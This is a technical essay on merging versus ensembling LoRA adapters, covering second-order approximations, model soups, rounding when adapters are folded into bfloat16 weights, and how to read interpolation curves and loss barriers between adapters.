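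The excess of 0.5625 equals −¼ times the difference in w₂ times the difference in w₁, where w₂ belongs to the later layer and w₁ to the earlier one. The correction term for factor averaging has the same form, with B in place of w₂ and A in place of w₁. Product averaging removes the cross terms within each adapter, but the merged network still passes the output of one adapter's first layer into the other adapter's second layer.

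Prediction ensembling cannot create such a barrier. The usual training losses, squared error and cross-entropy, are convex functions of the prediction, so the loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the same weighted average of the two models' losses. The line-based barrier is therefore zero for any two models on any data, though accuracy has no such guarantee. In *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that when several models are trained together as an ensemble, the training objective is convex over distributions of models. The objective for product averaging is generally not convex, because the averaged weights affect the loss through the whole network.

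### When a merged model approximates an ensemble

A second-order expansion shows how far apart the two methods are. Let θ̄ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂ be the merged weights and δ = θ₁ − θ₂ the difference between the models. Expanding each model's output around θ̄ gives

f(θ₁) ≈ f(θ̄) + (1 − λ)∇f·δ + ½(1 − λ)²δᵀHδ,

f(θ₂) ≈ f(θ̄) − λ∇f·δ + ½λ²δᵀHδ,

where H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. In the weighted average the first-order terms cancel, which leaves

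ensemble output − merged output ≈ ½λ(1 − λ)δᵀHδ.

The gap is small if the models are close together or if the output is nearly linear in the weights between them. It shrinks with the square of the distance between the models. Halving both adapters' updates in the two-layer example gives an ensemble output of 1.125x and a merged output of about 1.266x, so the gap falls from 0.56x to 0.14x. Adapters are usually small updates to a shared base, which makes merging a more accurate approximation of ensembling, though long training or a high learning rate makes it less accurate.

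*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the same result for any number of models. The outputs of the merged model and the ensemble differ by an amount of order Δ², where Δ is the largest distance from any model's weights to the average. The lemma gives no constant, so a user can't determine from it whether two particular models are close enough for merging to approximate ensembling.

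A difference in outputs may help or hurt. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, worked out the effect on the loss of a classifier. They call a weight average of fine-tuned models a soup, and they compare it with an ensemble that averages logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. Leaving out a factor that rescales the logits, their approximation is

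loss of merged model − loss of ensemble ≈ ½λ(1 − λ)[−L″(λ) + E Var(Δf)].

L″(λ) is the second derivative of the loss along the straight line between the models. Δf is the difference between the two models' logits for each class. The variance of Δf is over the classes, weighted by the merged model's probabilities, and E is the average over inputs.

The formula follows from the expansion above. The difference in loss is the gap in outputs multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. That product is also one of the two terms in L″(λ), and for cross-entropy the other term is exactly the variance.

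If the loss curves upwards along the line, as it does in a bowl-shaped basin, the first term favours the merged model. The variance in the second term is never negative, so that term favours the ensemble unless the variance is zero. A smooth basin alone therefore does not guarantee that the merged model will match the ensemble. With two classes, the variance is p(1 − p)d², where p is the merged model's probability for one class and d is how much the gap between the two logits differs between the models. This is 0.25d² at p = 0.5 and about 0.01d² at p = 0.99, so the second term favours the ensemble most on inputs where the models' logit gaps differ widely and the merged model is unsure.

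Wortsman and colleagues tested the approximation on fine-tuned image classifiers. It correlated strongly with the true difference in loss when they excluded models trained at the highest learning rate, 0.0001, whose weights had moved far from their starting point.

### Soups and ensembles in practice

The main experiment in *Model soups* fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, 72 times on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. A uniform soup averages all the models. A greedy soup considers them in order of accuracy on held-out data and keeps each one only if it does not make the average worse. The last column below averages five test sets whose images differ from the training data, such as sketches. Accuracies are in percent:

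| Method | Forward passes per input | ImageNet | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best individual model | 1 | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 1 | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 1 | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble | one per model | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy ensemble | one per selected model | 81.90 | 49.44 |

The greedy soup gained 0.65 points on ImageNet, compared with 1.52 for the greedy ensemble, but it did better on the shifted images. When only two models were combined, ensembles were also usually ahead on ImageNet and soups ahead under shift. At low learning rates the two methods performed alike, but neither did very well. At moderate rates both did well, and at high rates the ensemble pulled ahead as the soup got worse.

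Ramé and colleagues offered an explanation of what averaging gains and when it stops helping. For squared error and M models trained by random draws of the same procedure, they split the expected error of the weight average into four parts:

bias² + (1/M) × variance + ((M − 1)/M) × covariance + a term of order Δ².

Bias is the error that remains in the average prediction over all possible training runs. Variance measures how much one run's prediction departs from that average, and covariance measures how much two runs' predictions depart from it together. Ueda and Nakano derived these three parts for prediction ensembles in 1996. The fourth, which Ramé and colleagues call locality, is the added error from averaging weights instead of predictions.

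For example, if the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.6, the two middle terms add up to 1 for a single model, 0.8 for two models and 0.65 for eight, and their sum never falls below 0.6. If all runs make identical predictions, the covariance equals the variance and averaging does not help. Averaging more models does not change the bias either, so a mistake common to all of them remains. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this by showing that weight averaging failed on digit images whose colour predicted the label in training but the opposite label in testing.

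Diversity lowers the covariance, but it tends to move the models' weights further apart, which raises the locality term. Ramé and colleagues trained 20 networks per dataset with moderately varied settings and tested them on kinds of images absent from training. Over five datasets, the average accuracy was 64.6% for a single network, 67.1% for the ensemble and 66.8% for the weight average. When all runs also began from the same trained output layer, the figures were 65.6%, 67.2% and 67.6%. The differences between the two ways of averaging are small, but sharing an initial output layer appears to help the weight average in particular. With extreme settings, or with output layers that started from different random values, the weight average could do worse than the individual networks. This could also happen when merging adapters that come with a newly added output layer.

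Both papers mostly studied fully fine-tuned image models. Wang and colleagues tested the idea on adapters for the language model Llama-3-8B, using eight sets of commonsense questions. A single rank-32 adapter averaged 84.97%, while the product average of eight such adapters, trained independently on the same data, scored 87.00%. The merged adapter has rank 256, but a single adapter trained at that rank reached only 82.75%, so the extra capacity does not explain the gain, though a reduction in variance would.

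Wang and colleagues' ensembles did better again, scoring 89.14% and 89.33% with two training methods, compared with 87.14% and 87.31% for product averages of adapters trained by the same methods. However, they trained the eight members of each ensemble jointly, which they count as eight times as much training. They did not report an ensemble of the independent adapters, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of averaging predictions and joint training. In their small image and toy experiments, joint training alone made ensembles substantially better. More than half of the gap on language tasks comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the ensembles lead by about 9 points. Their average lead on the other seven tasks is about 1 point.

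The later results support the main 2022 claim, that averaging the weights of independently fine-tuned models can beat any one of them without using more resources at run time, and extend it to adapters. The accuracy lost by merging adapters instead of ensembling their predictions is still poorly measured.

### Cost, calibration and disagreement

An ensemble of adapters takes little storage because its members share one copy of the base model. Running the ensemble takes a lot of computation, because the models' internal states differ after the first adapted layer and each model needs its own pass through the rest of the base. When the models generate text, they repeat these passes for every token (a word or part of a word), with all members continuing the same text. The members must also choose from the same set of answers, so a sentiment classifier and a topic classifier have no common prediction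 to average, although a user could still merge their adapters.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that an ensemble takes about three times the training time and peak memory of a single adapter. Memory need not rise that much if the user trains the adapters one after another on the same base. The paper's own method learns a probability distribution over one adapter's weights, using 1.003 times the memory and 1.229 times the training time. The user can then draw several samples of the weights to estimate confidence, or merge the mean adapter into the base.

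Ensembles have a clearer advantage in calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If one member gives an answer a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.05, their average is 0.5, and a user who sees both numbers knows that the models disagree. A merged model gives only one probability, which may be close to 0 or 1. Wortsman and colleagues compared a soup and an ensemble of 20 models that differed only in their random seeds. The ensemble improved calibration, but the soup did not improve it as much. Even a soup that matches an ensemble's accuracy is therefore not a substitute for it when users need reliable confidence estimates.

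An ensemble's confidence also depends on whether it averages probabilities or logits. Suppose two members give an answer probabilities of 0.99 and 0.40. The average probability is about 0.70. Averaging the logits and converting the result back to a probability gives 0.89, because a very confident member has more influence on an average of logits.

Researchers still train several adapters to measure uncertainty. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) trains five rank-8 adapters with different seeds for each base model and uses the ensemble to estimate uncertainty that comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. Five runs with the same data and settings provide fairly little diversity. *Soft Specialists* (2026) instead trains the adapters as an interacting group, while *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (2026) studies a low-loss curve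 between adapters and adds a penalty that makes the models along it more diverse. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026), the earlier LoRA-Ensemble method keeps much of the accuracy and calibration benefit of an ensemble of whole networks while using a fraction of the resources.

Diversity can also come from the data. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) groups datasets that give better results when trained on together, then trains an adapter for each group. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning of a quantized model (one stored at low precision), this improved accuracy by 10% but used 8% more computation and 9 gigabytes more memory. Accuracy levelled off at three groups. Part of the improvement presumably comes from keeping incompatible datasets apart rather than from averaging away random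 errors.

### Output composition in the QLoRA study

*Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) reports that combining adapters' outputs works better than averaging their weights. The study combines these outputs within a layer and includes no prediction ensemble, so it doesn't show whether ensembling predictions works better than merging weights.

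QLoRA trains ordinary adapters on a base model stored at low precision. Lorandi and Belz trained three adapters to write text with a requested sentiment and two to write on a requested topic, using different datasets, and combined them in three ways. "Output averaging" averages what the adapters add in each layer, which is product averaging by the identity above. "Output summing" adds these contributions without dividing by the number of adapters. For "weight averaging", the code averages A and B separately, according to an appendix, which is factor averaging with its cross terms. The formula in the main text instead averages whole updates, which would be identical to output averaging.

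Classifiers then checked how often the generated text had the requested attribute. These are the average scores over all test sets, in percent:

| Base model | Adapters combined | Sum of updates | Product averaging | Factor averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3 sentiment | 85.66 | 81.04 | 80.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 sentiment | 87.35 | 79.79 | 81.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 sentiment | 83.06 | 81.31 | 79.19 |
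| Llama 3 8B | 2 topic | 63.61 | 60.97 | 53.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 topic | 63.41 | 58.85 | 52.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 topic | 65.46 | 58.01 | 53.58 |

Summing does best in every row. The sum is just the product average multiplied by two or three, so these results are evidence that the averaged updates were too weak for these tasks. Lorandi and Belz suggest instead that summing preserves the structure each adapter has learned, whereas merging the weights loses it. But adding the same sum to the base weights would give the same model, apart from rounding. Testing a single adapter, or the product average, at a larger scale would show whether summing has any advantage besides its size.

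For the sentiment adapters, product averaging scores higher than factor averaging on two base models and lower on the third, with gaps of about 2 points or less. The gap is much larger for the topic adapters, at 4 to 7 points, but the factor-averaging scores are doubtful. On all three base models, the factor average of the two topic adapters scores within 1.3 points of one of them, the DBpedia adapter, used alone. For both Llama models, two different pairs of sentiment adapters have identical factor-averaging scores, to two decimals, on all three datasets used for training. Lorandi and Belz do not explain these matches. An evaluation that sometimes loaded only one adapter could produce them, so the study adds little to the case against factor averaging.

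### Rounding when an adapter is folded in

The layer-level identity holds in exact arithmetic, but many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two to three significant decimal digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, so if a base weight is 1 and an adapter adds 0.003, the sum rounds back to 1. Rounding erases any change smaller than about 0.2% of the weight. An adapter that runs separately avoids this loss because its small numbers stay in their own matrices until it has computed its output.

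Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, measured the effect on 51 adapted versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They had trained the adapters to stop the models from following misleading hints in multiple-choice questions. Before looking at the results, they decided to accept a folded model only if its answers agreed with the unfolded model's on at least 99% of 3,406 prompts and three summary rates each moved by no more than 2 percentage points. Only 3 of the 51 passed, and agreement ranged from 92.4% to 99.1%.

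The changed answers largely cancelled out, so most of the summary rates moved very little. The exception was a reinforcement learning method. Merging its adapters into Gemma's weights raised the rate at which the model followed unfamiliar kinds of hints by 5.9 percentage points, which undid part of the training. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the method's update being small and spread over many weights, so rounding removed more of it.

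These tests folded in one adapter at a time. Averaging several adapters could make the problem worse, because it divides each update by the number of adapters before rounding. Anyone comparing a folded merge with an ensemble of separately running adapters should therefore first check how much folding changes a single adapter, or keep the merged update in a separate, concatenated adapter. Otherwise they may attribute rounding errors to averaging.

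## What an interpolation curve shows and what it hides

Most evidence about linear mode connectivity comes from interpolation curves, which are easy to misread. A drop in performance halfway between two adapters may mean that the loss surface has a ridge there, or only that averaging their low-rank factors has cancelled most of what both adapters learned.

### How to draw a curve

An experimenter first chooses a path between the two adapters, normally the factor path or the product path. The factor path includes a correction term, so the same pair can give a dip on one path and a flat line on the other. The experimenter then chooses a grid of λ values, usually evenly spaced from 0 to 1. At each value, they build the mixture, run it on a fixed set of examples and record the loss, the accuracy or both. A barrier appears as a hump in the loss and usually as a dip in the accuracy.

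The curve also depends on which examples are used to compute the loss. *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* plots the loss on training data and finds peaks midway between separately trained adapters on the factor path. It also trains whole curved paths from scratch, which have low training loss along their length but do not consistently do better on test data. A path that is smooth on the training examples may therefore be less smooth on new ones.

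Vertical scales also vary. A drop of 5 points matters more if the endpoints score 30% than if they score 95%, and *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023) proposes normalizing the barrier to account for test accuracy when comparing datasets. For adapters, it is more informative to ask how much of the improvement from training survives:

share of gain kept = (mixture − untuned model) / (single adapter − untuned model),

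where each term is an accuracy on the same test. The share is 1 if the mixture matches a single adapter and 0 if it matches the untuned model. It is negative if merging has done more damage than removing the adapters would.

### Curves for one task

If accuracy stays flat along the whole path between two adapters, they are linearly mode connected on that path, as far as the test can measure. But a flat curve means little if the adapters barely change the accuracy. Zhuang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 11 sets of images. On food photographs, the untuned model scores 86.1% and an ordinary adapter 85.2%, so a merge that erased both adapters would still produce a flat curve. On satellite images, the untuned model scores 47.5% and the adapter 92.1%, so a flat curve would be good evidence that the mixtures keep what the adapters learned.

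If the curve is higher in the middle than at either end, some mixtures beat both adapters, as would be expected if averaging cancels some of their separate errors. The even average may not be the best mixture, and the gain may be too small to matter.

A dip means there is a barrier on the chosen path. On the product path, this is a barrier between the two adapted models in the ordinary sense, but on the factor path it may not be, because sign-flipped factors can produce a dip even between two identical models. A dip also doesn't show that the mixtures are worse than the untuned model, which is usually missing from the plot.

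### Curves for two tasks

Adapters for different tasks need two curves, one for each test. In a steady trade, accuracy on the first task falls as accuracy on the second rises, and neither curve drops below both of its endpoints. Whether the middle is useful depends on how the curves bend. Suppose that each adapter scores 90% on its own task and 50% on the other's:

| Mixture | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Barrier measured from the line |
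|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, straight curves | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Midpoint, curves that bend upwards | 87% | 87% | 0 |
| Midpoint, valley | 45% | 45% | 25 points |

The first two rows have no line-based barrier, but if the untuned model also scores 50%, the midpoint in the first row has lost half of what each adapter gained. So two adapters can be connected in this sense and still merge poorly.

In the valley, the mixture does worse on each task than the adapter trained only on the other task. Diluting the two updates would not normally cause this, so a valley suggests interference, though one should again compare the mixture with the untuned model.

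Averaging over many tests can hide these differences. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, mixed whole language models rather than adapters. Each pair consists of a model that answers directly (λ = 0) and one that reasons at length first (λ = 1). The table gives accuracies in percent on mathematics problems:

| Pair and test | λ = 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
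|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, average of five tests | 78.4 | 81.0 | 85.3 | 89.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its reasoning version, average of five tests | 34.6 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 66.2 | 67.3 |
| Same 7B pair, GSM8K | 55.3 | 85.5 | 91.9 | 91.2 | 89.6 |
| Same 7B pair, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 36.7 | 43.3 |

The 7B average rises steadily, but accuracy on GSM8K's easy school problems peaks in the middle, and accuracy on AIME's hard competition problems improves mostly near the reasoning end. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the dip at 0.5 amounts to one problem. A smooth accuracy curve can also hide an abrupt change in behaviour. For the Qwen3-4B pair, the reported rate of thinking-style answers is 0% at λ = 0.3, 64% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

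### Early curves from bottleneck adapters

In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) drew detailed curves for T5-base, a fairly small language model. They scored 24 evenly spaced mixtures between each pair of endpoints and averaged three runs. They used bottleneck adapters rather than LoRA. These are small two-layer networks inserted into the frozen model, with a nonlinear function between the layers. That function prevents the two layers from being multiplied into a single matrix, so there is no product path. Interpolating the adapters' weights is closest to factor averaging.

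When two adapters differed only in the order of their training examples, accuracy dipped near the midpoint by an amount Qin and colleagues call negligible. Accuracy dropped sharply when the adapters started from different random weights. Two adapters trained on separate halves of MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, were also well connected. So for these adapters, sharing a starting point mattered more than sharing training examples. One likely reason is that the hidden neurons of a bottleneck adapter can be in any order, and different random starts lead to different orders.

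Some mixtures did better than either endpoint. For pairs that differed in data order, Qin and colleagues chose the best mixture on one set of MNLI examples and tested it on another. The mixture beat the better of the two adapters by 0.15 to 0.31 percentage points, depending on the length of training. They chose the better adapter by its test score, so the comparison slightly favoured the adapter over the mixture.

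Full fine-tuning gave much flatter curves than adapters, and Qin and colleagues suggest that training more parameters may improve connectivity. However, the bottleneck adapters started from unrelated random weights, while the fully fine-tuned models started from the same pretrained weights with different random noise added. The fully fine-tuned pairs therefore started out much more alike, which could explain their flatter curves even if parameter count had no effect.

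Full fine-tuning also produces a steady trade-off between related datasets. Qin and colleagues interpolated from a model trained on MNLI to one trained on ANLI, a harder dataset for the same task, and from a model trained on film reviews to one trained on Yelp reviews. In both cases, accuracy on the first dataset fell almost continuously while accuracy on the second rose, with no valley in between.

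They also used four mixtures along the MNLI–ANLI path to check which training examples changed between correct and incorrect. As the mixture moved away from MNLI, the model first started to misclassify examples that had been difficult during training, and only later the easy ones. As it moved towards ANLI, the model classified the easy examples correctly first. Models at two points on such a path can therefore have the same accuracy but be correct on quite different sets of examples.

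For less similar tasks, the amount of pretraining changed the shape of the curves. Qin and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch and, at several stages, adapted copies of it to MNLI and to SST-2, a sentiment dataset. Each adapted copy scored near chance on the other task. With more pretraining, the range of mixtures that did well on both tasks widened, and after 60,000 steps no mixture did poorly on both. LoRA users normally start from models with far more pretraining, which is encouraging, but the experiment does not test LoRA's factors.

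### CoTo's test with two random seeds

Zhuang and colleagues trained two LoRA adapters for the same task from different random seeds, interpolated their factors and measured accuracy on eight sets of commonsense questions. At the midpoint, ordinary LoRA averaged 39%, and adapters trained with CoTo, their layer-dropping method, averaged 79%. CoTo's curve was also higher and flatter along the rest of the path, and its accuracy was higher on all eight sets.

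The same paper gives the accuracies of single adapters on these tasks for two base models:

| Base model | Ordinary LoRA | CoTo |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 77.6% | 80.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 80.8% | 85.0% |

Averaging two ordinary adapters lowers the score by about 40 points, compared with 2 to 6 points for two CoTo adapters, whichever base model one uses for the comparison. Zhuang and colleagues copied the scores for ordinary adapters from an earlier paper, so the true endpoints of the curve could differ by a few points. The recommended learning rate on these tasks is 0.00001 for ordinary LoRA and 0.00005 for CoTo. A higher rate usually moves adapters further apart, so this difference probably does not explain CoTo's advantage.

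A score of 39% is close to guessing. Three of the eight tasks offer two possible answers, one offers three and four offer four, so random choices would average

(3 × 50 + 33.3 + 4 × 25) / 8 ≈ 35%.

The ordinary midpoint has therefore lost nearly all ability to choose the right answer, or at least to give it in a form the test accepts. When a test requires written answers in a fixed format, formatting errors alone can lower a model's score to chance or below.

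### A harmful region or a cancelled update?

This drop could occur because the merged update at the midpoint damages abilities that the base model already had. It could also occur because the two adapters largely cancel, leaving a model close to the base, which never learned the test's format. The base model's score would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhuang and colleagues do not report it for the commonsense tasks, so what follows is an inference.

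Algebra shows that cancellation alone could produce a curve of this shape. For two equal rank-one adapters on perpendicular directions, the factor average has a size of

λ² + (1 − λ)²

relative to either original. This is 1 at the ends, 0.625 at λ = 0.25 and 0.5 in the middle. Half of the remaining squared size belongs to cross terms that neither adapter trained. The useful part shrinks most at the midpoint, and accuracy would dip there even if the base model were surrounded by perfectly harmless weights.

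Some image experiments allow a better check, because the untuned scores are known. In an earlier version of the CoTo work, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CopRA*, split each of two datasets into five parts, trained an adapter on each part from a different seed, and averaged the factors of all five. These are the results, with the untuned scores from the later paper:

| Dataset | Training method | Untuned model | Single adapters | Five merged | Share of gain kept |
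|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | Ordinary | 43.6% | 69.2% | 54.4% | 42% |
| Textures | CopRA | 43.6% | 69.2% | 64.1% | 80% |
| Human actions | Ordinary | 66.7% | 85.2% | 73.0% | 34% |
| Human actions | CopRA | 66.7% | 85.6% | 79.3% | 66% |

Every merged model is worse than a single adapter but better than the untuned model, which fits a weakened update much better than a harmful region. Accuracy is not proportional to the size of an update, so a share of 42% does not mean that 42% of the update survives. A weakened update may plausibly explain part of the commonsense dip too, but the tasks, models and ranks are different. If the untuned LLaMA model scored well above 39% on the same test, the merged update would have to be doing some harm, presumably through its cross terms.

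Two further tests would settle the matter for a given pair. The first is to multiply the merged update by two or four and evaluate it again. Performance should recover if the update was only weakened and get worse if it was harmful. The second is to evaluate the product average at the same λ. If only the factor average fails, the dip is little evidence about the surface between the two adapted models.

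### Aligning the factors before averaging

Zhuang and colleagues also plotted curves for the 11 image datasets. Single adapters of rank 2 averaged 83.0% with ordinary training and 83.5% with CoTo, compared with 65.1% for untuned CLIP. CoTo's mixtures were again consistently more accurate than ordinary ones, although the endpoints were almost equally accurate.

They then tried to remove the effect of the arbitrary choice of factors. Replacing the second adapter's factors with B₂P and P⁻¹A₂ changes the path between the factors but not the path between the products. They learned the invertible matrix P that brought the factor average closest to the product average. This alignment raised the curves for both training methods, but CoTo's remained higher.

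The improvement for ordinary LoRA shows that part of its dip came from how the adapters happened to store their updates. Alignment cannot remove the rest if the adapters use different directions. In the perpendicular rank-one example, P is a single number p, and the size of the correction at the midpoint is

¼√((1 + p²)(1 + 1/p²)).

This has a minimum of 0.5 at p = 1, where there is no alignment. If the second adapter is instead a sign-flipped copy of the first, setting p = −1 removes the correction completely.

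Zhuang and colleagues (2024) learn P by minimizing what they call an upper bound on the difference between the two averages, λ(1 − λ) times the sum ‖B₁ − B₂P‖ + ‖A₁ − P⁻¹A₂‖. The true difference depends on the product of the matrices B₁ − B₂P and A₁ − P⁻¹A₂, and the product of their norms can exceed the sum. If both norms are 3, the product is 9 and the sum is 6. The bound holds if neither norm is above 2, which may well be true of small adapters. Otherwise, the method could miss a better P.

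Zhuang and colleagues attribute CoTo's remaining lead to training that makes the layers contribute more evenly. That is plausible, but imperfect alignment could also explain some of the lead. Product curves for the same pairs would distinguish the two explanations, since no choice of P can change those curves. Zhuang and colleagues averaged the factors instead to keep the rank low, though they acknowledge earlier evidence that averaging the products is more accurate.

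### Accuracy can hide changes in loss

Accuracy records only whether the model's most probable answer is correct. If the probability of the right answer to a two-way question falls from 0.90 to 0.51, accuracy does not change, but the cross-entropy loss rises from 0.11 to 0.67. If the probability then falls to 0.49, the answer becomes wrong, but the loss rises only to 0.71. Accuracy can therefore stay flat along an interpolation path while the loss rises a lot, or drop sharply when the loss rises only slightly.

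Accuracy and loss often agree. Qin and colleagues found that a drop in performance generally went with a loss barrier, so they put the accuracy curves in their main text. But the exceptions matter to anyone who uses a model's probabilities. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of ensembling a pair of image classifiers. Averaging probabilities instead of logits gave a loss about 10% lower (0.167 versus 0.185), with nearly the same accuracy (95.74% versus 95.79%).

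Accuracy can also make a useless model look fairly competent. Zhuang and colleagues merged ordinary adapters for six text-classification tasks on the DeBERTa-v3 model. On MRPC, the paraphrase task, the factor average scored 68.38% and the product average 31.62% at one learning rate. These add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one model always answered yes and the other always no. The model that scored 68% has probably stopped distinguishing paraphrases from other sentence pairs, though on a curve its score might look like a moderate loss from the 89% of a single adapter.

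### A coarse grid can miss a narrow feature

The loss along the path between two adapters is continuous, but it can still rise and fall between grid points, within limits set by its steepness. If the loss never changes faster than K per unit of λ, and neighbouring grid points are h apart, the loss between them can exceed the mean of their two values by at most Kh/2. With K = 4, a test at only 0, 0.5 and 1 could miss a rise of up to 1.0 above that mean. Qin and colleagues' grid, with h = 0.04, could miss at most 0.08. Experimenters rarely know K, but whatever its value, halving the grid spacing halves the bound.

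Kiss and colleagues found that test accuracy rose slightly just inside each endpoint before falling towards the middle, a real feature that a coarse grid would miss. They trained 100 ResNet-20 image classifiers from scratch at each of several widths, paired them, reordered the neurons of one network in each pair to match the other, and tested 25 mixtures. For networks 16 times the standard width, mixtures with about 10% of the other network were on average 0.18 percentage points more accurate than the nearer endpoint. Without this reordering, mixtures at the same λ were 0.07 points less accurate than the nearer endpoint.

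Moving the same distance in a random direction had no such effect, so the gain depends on moving towards another trained network. The gain is also tiny, about 18 of the 10,000 test images, and its standard deviation across pairs was 0.14 points, so one curve from one pair could not establish it. Kiss and colleagues' networks are aligned image classifiers, and nobody has shown that LoRA adapters have similar peaks. The finding does show that the best mixture may lie close to one endpoint, where a plot with only the midpoint has no data, but it doesn't suggest that large barriers commonly go undetected between grid points.

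Small test sets limit what a finer grid can show. With 500 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of one score is about 1.8 points. Testing every mixture on the same questions gives more precise estimates of the differences between them, but confirming a rise or dip of a point or two usually takes several adapter pairs.

### One line is a small part of the surface

An interpolation curve samples one line through a space with millions of dimensions. A barrier on that line does not rule out a curved path around it. Even if the lines between every pair of three adapters are flat, the average of all three may be poor, because it lies on none of those lines. Qin and colleagues list the restriction to two solutions at a time as a limitation of their work.

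High cosine similarity between the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same ancestor is weak evidence that they share a basin. Yang, Si and colleagues infer a shared basin for their direct and reasoning models because the similarity is above 0.99 in every layer, but even unrelated updates can leave weights this similar. If two adapters each change a weight matrix by 5% of its norm, in directions perpendicular to it and to each other, the cosine similarity between the resulting matrices is still 0.9975. The accuracies measured along the path between the direct and reasoning models are much better evidence that the two can be mixed.

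A curve also depends on the training recipe, so a single pair of adapters cannot represent LoRA in general. *Unveiling the Dynamics of Information Interplay in Supervised Learning* (2024) reports a dip between image classifiers on CIFAR-10 that disappeared when the learning rate was lowered to 0.0003. Qin and colleagues found that longer training sometimes deepened the dip between bottleneck adapters.

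### What a paper needs to report

Readers first need to know which path was used, because "we interpolated the adapters" could mean either the factors or the products. For a factor path, they also need to know whether the adapters started from the same A and whether anyone aligned them afterwards. Tian and colleagues' distinction between copies of one model and networks with separate random starts also applies here, because two adapters with a common A are a much easier case than two with independent ones. A full description of the endpoints also includes the rank, scale, target layers, learning rate and length of training.

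The plot should show the scores of both adapters and the untuned model on the same test, along with the chance level where there is one. It should give loss as well as accuracy, label the data as training or test, and show each task separately before averaging. It should also mark the λ values tested and show the spread over several adapter pairs, so that readers can judge small peaks and dips. If the experimenter picks the best λ, the final score should come from examples that were not used to choose it.

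For a dip between adapters trained on the same task, like CoTo's, three extra evaluations would be more informative than a finer grid of λ values: the untuned model, the product average at λ = 0.5, and the factor average with its update scaled up.

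## Whether independently trained adapters lie in one loss basin

Two adapters can share a loss basin in one sense but not in another, because "the same basin" can mean at least three things. Researchers often take a loss barrier between two models as a sign that they lie in separate basins.

### Three meanings of "the same basin"

Two solutions share a basin, in the sense that matters most for merging, if the loss stays low along the straight line between them. This property is called linear mode connectivity. A weaker definition allows the low-loss path to curve, and a stronger one requires low loss at every weighted average of several solutions.

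Two solutions can be connected by a low-loss path even if the loss rises along the straight line between them. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is (y − x²)², which is zero everywhere on the parabola y = x². The solutions (−1, 1) and (1, 1) both lie on this parabola, so the loss stays at zero along the curve between them. Along the straight line between them, the loss rises to 1 at the midpoint, (0, 1).

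Models can have low loss on the straight line between every pair and still have high loss elsewhere in the region they span. Suppose mixing three models with weights a, b and c, which sum to one, gives a loss of 27abc. On the line between any two of the models, the third weight is zero, so the loss is zero. At the average of all three, the loss is 27 × (1/3)³ = 1.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) precisely defines a basin in the whole-region sense. A region is an ε-convex basin if the loss at any weighted average of its points exceeds the same weighted average of their losses by at most ε. The barrier along the straight line between any two models in the basin is therefore at most ε.

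### Barriers between factors and barriers between models

With adapters, one also has to specify whether the interpolation is between the low-rank factors or the full weight matrices. For example, flipping the signs of both factors leaves the model unchanged, but there is a loss barrier on the straight line between the original and flipped factors.

At rank 2, a curved path avoids this barrier. Let one adapter have the factors B and A and the other −B and −A, and let Q(φ) be the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates by an angle φ. The factors BQ(φ) and Q(φ)ᵀA always multiply to BA, and as φ goes from 0° to 180° they turn from B and A into −B and −A. The two sets of factors therefore lie in a curved valley, while the full weight matrices are identical and there is no distance to cross. (If the second adapter flips the sign of only one inner dimension, and BA has rank 2, even a curved path has to pass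 through different updates on the way.)

Any path between the factors of two adapters gives a path between the full weights, so a low-loss path between the factors, straight or curved, proves that some low-loss path joins the two adapted models. It does not prove that the straight line between the models has low loss, because a straight line between factors generally becomes a parabola in the full weights. For the same reason, a barrier on the straight line between the factors does not prove that there is one on the straight line between the full weights.

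Yao and colleagues observe that linear mode connectivity usually appears between models that share their early training or have been aligned. Two models adapted from the same base share their early training, but their separately initialized low-rank factors usually have neither shared training nor alignment, so one would expect more loss barriers between the factors than between the models.

### The LoRA-Curve study

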